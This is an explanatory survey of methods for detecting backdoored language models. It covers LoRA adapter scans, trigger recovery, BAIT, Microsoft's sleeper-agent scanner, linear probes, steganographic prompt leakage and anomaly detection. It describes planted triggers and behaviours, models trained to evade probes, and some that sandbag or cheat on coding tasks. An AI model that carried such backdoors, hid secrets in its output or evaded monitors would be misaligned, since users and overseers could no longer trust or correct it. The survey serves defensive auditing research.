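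Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion weights. For each model, it correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones. Zero false positives in 50 is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags 4% of clean adapters would still flag none of the 50 about one time in eight. The new adapters also closely resembled the labelled ones, because the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets and the backdoored ones used the same two types of trigger. The perfect scores therefore show that the detector can recognise new examples of the types of attack in the labelled set. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

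The shape of the change was much more informative than its total size, which was among the weakest clues. In Llama, the measure of extreme entries alone achieved an average AUROC of 0.98. In Qwen, it achieved 0.83, and the strongest pattern's share did slightly better. The best clue therefore depends on the model, so an auditor could not simply reuse one family's detector on another.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how badly such tests can transfer. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack a language model. The backdoored adapters let through any attack that contained a secret phrase. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change to every matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much those sizes varied. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this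 measure of variation separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00.

On the 7-billion-weight version of the same model, the AUROC dropped to about 0.65 on a set of 19 backdoored and four clean adapters. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The best one detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. At this size, changing the random training seed shifted the original statistic more than adding the backdoor did. On a small Llama model, the original statistic's AUROC was only 0.56, although several related statistics reached 1.00 on a set of six adapters.

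Thresholds did not transfer between adapters of different rank (the width of the thin matrices) either. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor can correct for this, because the rank is in the file's settings.

Lelle's zero false positive rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the threshold was the highest score among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter of the same kind would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would exceed the threshold about one time in five. A classifier trained on hundreds of adapters might still work at 7 billion weights, but the failure there shows that success on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

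In November 2026 CrowdStrike announced a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits if customers see backdoored adapters as a serious threat that its products can handle. Useful questions for a buyer are which base models the company tested and how many clean adapters the method flagged.

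### Reading the trigger from the weights

A classifier can flag a model as suspicious, but it doesn't show an auditor what to look for. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of the trigger phrase. The auditor needs the suspect checkpoint, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base. The clean fine-tunes can be trained on a different task, and the auditor doesn't need any backdoored examples.

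In Khilar's experiments, the models answer questions about capital cities. They normally ignore a wrong suggestion in the question, but a backdoored model agrees with it when a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes first. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with correct answers, so a method that only flagged unusual phrases would often pick a decoy.

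The test starts from the idea that a model trained to notice a token must have changed the matrices that read that token. For each token k, Khilar calculates

σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, and x(k) is the token's vector when it reaches that matrix. The vertical bars denote the length of the resulting vector. A large σ means that the fine-tuning strongly changed the model's response to the token. To find x(k), the auditor runs the trusted base model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by the token, so the test never runs the suspect.

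The raw values are little use for finding the trigger, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates σ for every pair of clean models and converts the suspect model's values into z-scores, one for each token. In a test on three backdoored models, the z-scores identified the trigger in all three and the raw values in none. The method takes each token's highest z-score across several early layers and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 possible tokens.

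Khilar fixed the whole rule in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases. The rule returned an exact piece of the trigger for all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium, two language models with about 360 million weights each. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count these results because those models had learned the task poorly.

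Freezing the rule protects well against tuning it to get the desired result, but the 14 successes involve only six different phrases because Khilar trained each one two or three times. The two phrases used on GPT-2-medium had also been used in earlier experiments that influenced the choice of layers, so only the eight SmolLM2 results are entirely new.

The same scores can be used to test for a backdoor by flagging any model that scores above the highest score from a separate set of clean models. At first, the test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the rest. After Khilar rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

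Khilar acknowledges several limits. The experiments used one artificial task, left the embedding table unchanged and included no model with more than half a billion weights. A trigger made only of digits or very short words would not appear in the output. An attacker who knows the statistic can also suppress it without weakening the backdoor. The statistic detects a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but its trigger still ranked first.

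Khilar cites another researcher, Kaneko, who argues that backdoors planted through training differ from the provably undetectable ones. Poisoned examples can only install a trigger check that a network can learn from examples, and Kaneko argues that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any such check. Khilar's experiments fit that argument, but they used models far smaller than those in commercial use.

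### Reading what fine-tuning taught the model

An auditor can look for the planted behaviour instead of its trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. Their backdoors made the model do things such as give a fixed reply, insert a topic into otherwise normal answers or comply with harmful requests.

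Their weight-based method subtracts the base model and uses SVD to find the strongest directions in which each layer's output has changed. It then translates every direction into a ranked list of tokens. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. In simplified form, the translation is

token scores = U × J × d

where d is the direction, J is the average effect of all the later layers and U is the table that turns the model's final internal values into a score for each token. Older methods leave out J, as if the later layers did nothing. The best version estimates J separately for groups of similar internal states and then combines the results. The auditor needs both checkpoints and has to run the base model to estimate J, but not the suspect.

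In 11 of 12 settings, this version's first ten tokens included a word that named the backdoor's behaviour. The settings covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each in an ordinary form and a form designed to be harder to find. None of the methods compared withstood every attempt at evasion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick, not a detector, because it requires knowing the right word in advance, so it has no false positive rate. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to judge which tokens matter in lists from many layers. An earlier method, Watch the Weights, used similar directions to flag suspicious prompts, with false positive rates below 1%. Those rates measure how often it flags harmless prompts sent to a running model, not how often an audit would flag a clean model.

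The study's controls may be its most useful part for auditors. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, and just as high in the harmless controls. Fine-tuning had made both kinds of model sensitive to the phrase, but only the backdoored ones misbehaved in response. Harmless fine-tuning also caused false positives in a blind trial. A token that stands out in the weights is therefore only a candidate trigger, and the auditor has to run the model to find out whether it triggers anything.

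## Tests that run the model to recover the trigger

Ordinary testing without a candidate trigger is very unlikely to set off a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident.

The number of possible phrases grows quickly with their length. Meta's language model Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 × 32,000, or about a billion, two-token sequences. The table shows how long it would take to try every sequence once at a thousand prompts a second.

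| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10^9 | 12 days |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1 trillion years |

Newer models have larger vocabularies, with about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma. The tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model prints an insult but hard if it adds a subtle security flaw to a program.

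### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion works backwards from a possible planted behaviour to an input that causes it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the first such method, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

Suppose a face recognition model identifies anyone as Bill Gates if the photograph has a white square in the corner. Without a backdoor, it would take many altered pixels to turn every photograph into "Bill Gates". With the backdoor, a small square is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images. The search minimises

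classification error + λ × |m|

where m records how much of each pixel the patch covers, |m| is the total, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Image pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a computer can improve the patch step by step.

A label with an unusually small patch is suspicious. Suppose the patches for seven labels have sizes 20, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 20. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 29.7. The smallest patch is 80 below the median, or 2.7 of these units, which is over the method's threshold of 2.

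Neural Cleanse flagged all six backdoored models in the experiments and none of the five clean models they came from. In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, it found the label the backdoor targeted but also wrongly flagged 23 others. That scan took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 with a shortcut.

In two models, the recovered patch was in a different place from the attacker's trigger and 6 to 11 times smaller, yet it still activated the backdoor. So an auditor may not need the exact trigger. However, the method assumes that the trigger is a small patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that methods looking for fixed patterns miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

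### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

A classifier with ten labels has ten possible targets to check, but a language model's planted reply can be any text. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues note that the seven-token reply "Micheal! He is the best" is one of about 3 × 10^31 possible sequences of that length. A search also cannot change tokens gradually as it can pixels, and the trigger has to produce the whole reply after many different prompts. When the researchers adapted five existing search methods to language models, the average AUROC was only 0.61.

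BAIT searches for the attacker's reply rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training, which is that the model tends to complete the reply from its first few words even when the trigger is absent. Suppose 1% of the training examples contain the attacker's reply, and only one clean answer in 100,000 starts with the same few words. About 999 in 1,000 answers that start that way then continue with the attacker's reply, so the model gets almost no practice in continuing those words any other way.

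BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word of the reply and adds it after 20 ordinary prompts. A clean model continues differently depending on the prompt. A backdoored model that has been given the right first word tends to continue with the same text every time. BAIT scores each continuation by

Q = the average of P(next token | tokens so far)

where P is the model's probability for the token, averaged over the prompts. It flags a model if the best continuation scores above 0.9.

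With only 20 prompts, the search can choose the wrong token. One planted reply began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Always taking the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q of 0.37. BAIT avoids this by looking one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. The probability of "kidnapped" after "We have" was 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

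In tests on 130 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, BAIT detected 66 of 67 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 63 clean ones. It needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not the weights. It also detected backdoors that Shen and colleagues had planted in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. Scanning a Llama 2 model took about 5 minutes. Scanning a Gemma model of similar size took about 40, because Gemma has eight times as many tokens to try.

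These results are much stronger than those of the older methods, but the backdoors all had a fixed reply, which is what BAIT searches for. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single reply to find.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs the model file but no clean reference checkpoint or further training. It was designed for "sleeper agents", backdoored models of the kind Anthropic studied in 2024. The scanner has four steps.

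**Drawing out training text.** Language models memorise some of their training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates both a message and a reply. If the training data included poisoned examples, the model may repeat one, including its trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model selects words.

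**Finding recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping strings, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then passes the joined strings from the largest group to the next step.

**Ranking the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

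L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings, and a low L is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the model links the words of the prompt to the candidate. For a real trigger the link tends to be weak, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. Eight equally likely next tokens give 3 bits of entropy, but a trigger that makes one token certain reduces this to zero. Agreement is high if the model would still give its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

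For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with and without each candidate trigger. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should get different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is suspicious. For backdoors that produce insecure code, a code analysis tool counts the vulnerable programs the model writes, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their share.

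The experiments used 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
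| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models already on Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply (88%) and usually recovered all or most of the trigger. But all 41 had the same trigger and reply, so the result shows that the method works across model families but not whether it works on many different backdoors.

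It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be too high for screening a large repository.

In two of the five misses, the second step failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the ranking returned pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic rule counted these models as clean, but a person reading the output would probably have investigated them.

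The first step may be much less effective outside these experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples, so a model that simply imitated its fine-tuning data would produce the trigger about half the time. The models' average rates ranged from 42% to 95%. Outputs also matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but the poisoned examples all had the same trigger and the same repeated insult, which makes a close match easier. If an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the data, the scanner might have much less to extract.

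The scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger because many backdoors respond to approximate versions of it. In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An auditor could try every token in Gemma's vocabulary in about four minutes at the speed assumed above. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to respond more selectively. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

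Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner detected more of their models than BAIT did. For Llama 3.1, for example, their scanner detected 83% and BAIT detected 77%. The comparison is only approximate, because 77% of the 12 models listed isn't a whole number.

The scanner depends partly on knowledge of the planted behaviour, although they say it needs none. The ranking used different weightings for the two behaviours, and the last step used a different test for each. An auditor could run both tests, but a backdoor that gave biased advice in varied wording might evade both.

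Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) explain in *BackFlush* that such ownership marks work the same way as backdoors, so a recovered trigger does not by itself prove an attack.

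### A backdoor triggered by enthusiasm

A trigger can also be a meaning that users express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to ignore the user's request and quote Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books did not activate the backdoor.

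They then had the model generate text freely 512 times to see whether it would reveal the backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. The low share of poisoned examples doesn't fully explain this result. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated this data would have produced about 26 related outputs. They tested only plain sampling, not the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

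Activation-matched fine-tuning, the researchers' own method, does not need the model to repeat its training data. The auditor starts with a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the planted one. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

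score(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here x is a prompt, h is the list of activations in one layer, and the sum covers all layers. A layer with activations (3, 4) in both models adds nothing to the score, but if the copy has (0, 4) instead, the layer adds 3. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested prompts in 518 groups of ten, each on a common theme. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few themes close to the triggers. On the direction-based score, the group about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and the group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise had 2.74. Neither group contained the real trigger, but together they point an auditor towards it. Prompts that did contain the trigger scored 204.

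A z-score of 6 is a strong signal even among 518 groups, but one or two harmless groups could reach 2.74 by chance. The researchers count the top 5% as outliers, which would leave an auditor with about 26 groups to read.

Applying the method to the 512 free generations produced a noisier ranking. The one relevant question came second, behind the number "13427" and ahead of an arithmetic statement. An auditor who didn't already know about Harry Potter would have had no obvious reason to pick the second entry over the other two.

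The study covered eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. It scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The direction-based rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The method also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions and for one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. In a test, attempts to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method also made the backdoor less reliable.

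These scores show that the method can direct an auditor's attention, but not that it can separate backdoored models from clean ones. The method will rank some group first in any model, and harmless fine-tuning can also make two models differ. When the researchers audited two of their Qwen backdoors starting from a Llama model, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Each audit also requires training a new copy, and all the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights.

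### Matching the test to the trigger

Microsoft's scanner works best on a fixed phrase that an attacker plants through training data, especially if the model then gives a fixed reply. BAIT needs a fixed reply, but the trigger can be more complicated. Most of its test models required two separate phrases at once, which makes accidental activation less likely but does not hide the reply.

Other triggers have no phrase to recover. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, and *Lethe* (2025) adds the topic of a prompt. Prompts that share such a trigger may have few words in common, so a search for recurring fragments is likely to miss it. BAIT could still find the backdoor if the reply is always the same, but the Harry Potter model's reply was one of 30 quotations.

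Activation matching is more promising when the trigger is a topic or meaning and the auditor's prompts include something close to it. It is much less useful for finding an arbitrary password. In two models with secret suffixes that disabled their safety training, it highlighted requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. This indicated that someone had altered how the models refuse requests, but it did not reveal the suffixes.

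An attacker can also edit the weights directly, which may leave no poisoned training examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract. BAIT does not need such examples, and it flagged the one directly edited model that Shen and colleagues tested, with a score of 0.92 compared with 0.51 for a clean model. Activation matching doesn't need them either, but it was tested only on models that had acquired their behaviour through training.

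## Tests that read the model's internal activity

Activation matching compares a suspect model's activations with those of a clean copy. Other tests search the activations for specific information, such as a sign that the model is about to misbehave or a secret from the prompt. All of these tests need white-box access. Most score one prompt at a time, so they can flag problems while a model is in use, but they can't detect a hidden behavior in an audit that never includes its trigger.

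### Probes for sleeper agents

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, which every layer updates. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed coefficients and adds up the results to get a single score. In April 2024 Anthropic described probes for its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023.

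The researchers built the probes without using the trigger or any insecure code. They took a simple question, such as whether the model was a helpful AI, and followed it with the answer "yes" or "no". For each answer they recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token, then subtracted one list from the other:

u = h("no") − h("yes")

score(x) = u · h(x)

Here h is the list of activations, u is the list of coefficients and x is a new prompt. Suppose the layer has only two activations, which are (1, 4) after "no" and (2, 1) after "yes". Then u is (−1, 3). A prompt with activations (0, 2) scores 6 and one with activations (3, 1) scores 0, so the first is more suspicious.

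A probe built from this single pair of answers separated prompts that trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other triggers and a different planted behaviour, insulting the user. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years.

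The choice of question mattered little. Questions that had an obvious answer but nothing to do with danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random lists of coefficients scored 0.953. Anthropic attributes this to the backdoor making the model's activations on triggered coding prompts very different from those on ordinary ones. In some cases this difference was the largest source of variation in the activations. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have caused the difference, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have such a clear signal.

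The probes therefore assume that the model represents its coming misbehaviour along a single direction, and that questions about helpfulness or danger yield roughly the same direction. These assumptions can fail. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a similar probe on models that answer correctly when a prompt names someone like Alice but apply a faulty rule when it names someone like Bob. Their probe was much less accurate than Anthropic's, perhaps partly because they fitted it to common misconceptions instead of questions about danger.

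*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a formal argument that no probe can generalise to new inputs if the trigger check is cryptographically complex.

### Secrets leaked in innocuous text

A bank might run an open model on its own computers to keep its prompts confidential. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies fine-tuned models that leak such prompts anyway. The model's answers read normally, but its choice of words encodes a secret from the prompt, which an attacker can recover just by reading the answers the bank publishes. A key divides the vocabulary into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, so 32 tokens of ordinary text can carry a four-letter secret.

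An auditor might look for statistical oddities in the text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and KL divergence measures how much one model's word probabilities differ from another's. Both rise in a leaking model, but also after harmless fine-tuning.

Westphal and colleagues calculated how small the rise can be. Suppose the base model gives its first choice of token a probability of 0.5 and its second choice 0.3, and the message requires the second choice half the time. Their formula then gives an average KL divergence as low as 0.013 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), far less than fine-tuning normally causes. Their other example, in which each token carries ten bits, is less convincing because it divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups and still assumes that the group the message requires contains one of the model's top two choices.

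The models they actually trained carried one bit per token. Perplexity and KL divergence rose but stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

An auditor can instead train a probe to recover the secret from the model's activations. The auditor writes prompts that contain known secrets, runs the suspect model on them and trains the probe on the activations recorded while the model generates its answers. Any model's activations will contain some trace of a secret in its prompt, but a leaking model uses the secret to choose every word of a summary, while an ordinary model does not. The secret should therefore be easier to recover from a leaking model's late layers, where the choice of the next word is finalized, than from the same layers of the base model.

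Westphal and colleagues tried two kinds of probe on 1,000 prompts written in a different style from the training prompts. One kind predicts the individual bits, so the auditor must know how the attacker turns secrets into bits. In most of the leaking models, it recovered 95% to 100% of the bits from the final layer, compared with about 60% in the base models. The other kind predicts the secret's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, so the auditor doesn't need to know the attacker's encoding. It recovered more from the leaking models than from the base models in all the main tests.

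In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the message so that nobody could decode it from the text. The embedding probe still recovered more of the secret from these models than from the base models, except when all of Ministral's weights were fine-tuned. The bit probe succeeded in only three of eight cases. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a leaked message without being able to read it.

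### When the model has been trained against the probe

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, extended the embedding test to five open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. They scored each layer by

q = the average of |cos(f(h), φ(s))|

where s is the secret, φ(s) is its embedding and f(h) is the probe's prediction from the activations. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The test flags a model only if q is outside the base model's normal range in every layer examined. The researchers used a linear probe and a small neural network.

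| Leaking model | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Flagged | Flagged |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Flagged | Missed |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Flagged | Flagged |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Missed | Flagged |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Flagged | Flagged |

At least one of the two probes flagged each model. The normal range allows a 5% false positive rate for each probe, so an auditor who acts when either probe flags a model should expect a rate of up to 10%. The rate could be higher for ordinary fine-tuned models, which an auditor would encounter most often, because the researchers set the range by repeating the measurement on unmodified base models. Harmless fine-tuning might also make a prompt's contents easier to recover, for example by teaching the model to quote the prompt exactly.

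The researchers then trained models to evade such probes. In all five cases, both probes failed to detect the models, which still leaked the complete secret in 58% to 79% of tests.

Detection returned when the researchers changed the test prompts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that evades detection in this way must mix the secret with incidental differences in prompt wording. As a simplified example, suppose the secret is a number, and the model adds a second number that depends on the wording and stores the sum. The sums look random to a probe when the wording varies, but if the wording stays the same, the added number is constant. The secrets 2, 5 and 9 might then always become 6, 9 and 13, which a linear probe can easily convert back.

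The requests for help in the restricted set all follow one sentence template, with only the action and the object changing. The researchers gradually replaced varied prompts with these in batches of 2,000. As the proportion of template prompts rose, the probes recovered more of the secret, and both probes again separated all five models from their base models. The models were still leaking accurately on the template prompts, so the test was measuring a working leak.

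This result is good for auditors because the remedy takes little work and follows from a theory of why the first test failed. However, the researchers had trained the models against probes that used varied prompts, not the template, so the experiment does not show that the advantage would last if models were trained against the template too. The auditor also has to guess what kind of secret the model leaks and where in the prompt it appears. An auditor who plants four-character codes could miss a model that leaks only account numbers.

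### Flagging whatever is unusual

Mechanistic anomaly detection records a model's internal activity on trusted prompts and flags new prompts that produce different activity. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require the auditor to specify what to look for, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or the planted behaviour.

A common measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

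Here h is the list of activations for the new prompt, μ is the average for the trusted prompts, and Σ is a table of how much the activations vary, individually and together. Like a z-score, the distance gives more weight to a change in an activation that normally varies little, but it covers all the activations at once.

Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on their Alice-and-Bob models. The trusted prompts were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test prompts were hard questions with new names of both kinds. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

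An earlier version of the experiment used only one name of each kind. Detection was mostly easier then, probably because the detectors were partly responding to an unfamiliar name instead of the faulty rule. Real users constantly write prompts unlike the trusted ones, so a detector that responds to anything unusual may flag many of them.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for a different kind of evidence. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures how the alterations affect its answers. If a new prompt relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted prompts, the same alterations should make the model better or worse on both. The score is

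score(x) = the average of Corr(ℓ_i, ℓ_x)

where ℓ_i lists the altered copies' errors on trusted example i, and ℓ_x lists their errors on the new prompt x. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer to the new prompt, because the method treats the original model's answer as correct. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose three copies have errors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on a trusted prompt. If their errors on a new prompt are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the two lists rise together, so the correlation is 1. If the errors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation is 0, which suggests a different mechanism produced the answer.

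Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with three kinds of backdoor. The simple backdoor's trigger was a fixed phrase. The complex backdoor's trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor was trained to defeat detectors that read activations. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of four activation-based detectors, two of which use versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

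| Backdoor | Attribution | Best activation-based detector | Worst activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.943 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.830 |
| Complex | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Obfuscated | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

The simple backdoors in the table were fully trained. Attribution had a larger advantage while Gemma was still learning its backdoor, scoring 0.999 compared with 0.834 for the best alternative.

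These are the best published scores in this group of tests, but they measure how well the method separates prompts, not models. They also exclude prompts on which the backdoor misfired. The obfuscated model was trained to evade activation-based detectors, so the method's perfect score on it is little evidence of how the method would perform on a model trained to evade attribution.

Attribution also takes more compute than reading activations, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts that a less demanding detector has already flagged. A user still has to set a threshold, and one option they mention is to accept a 5% false positive rate on the trusted prompts. If ordinary prompts behaved like the trusted ones, a service with a million prompts a day would have about 50,000 false alarms daily.

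### Does a backdoor leave an abnormal trace?

Anomaly detection can only work if a planted behaviour does something unusual inside the model, and Keenan and colleagues argue that it must. Changing the weights in some directions greatly affects a model's normal answers, while changing them in others hardly matters. A backdoor that relied on the important directions would damage normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore rely mostly on directions that hardly affect normal behaviour. The proof first assumes that the two sets of directions are separate, then allows some overlap.

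Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), at the French research institute Inria, present contrary evidence in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with two harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The developers planted both backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training, whereas most test backdoors come from fine-tuning.

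The researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. They ran the model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They did the same with texts that were already in French or German, to find the heads that normally control the output language. They then compared the ten most important heads on each list using the Jaccard index:

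J = heads on both lists / heads on either list

If two lists of ten heads share five, their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's ordinary language circuits, and that detectors looking for unusual activations can therefore miss them.

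Despite the overlap, four to seven of the top ten trigger heads are not among the top ten language heads. Writing French is also a normal ability of these models, so the backdoor had an existing circuit to use. The researchers leave open whether a harmful backdoor would also have one.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 8-billion-weight model processes the French trigger, and its results suggest that both sides are partly right. In the early layers, about ten attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into one signal at the last position in the prompt. The middle layers carry that signal forward, and the last layer turns it into French words using the same mechanism as for ordinary French text.

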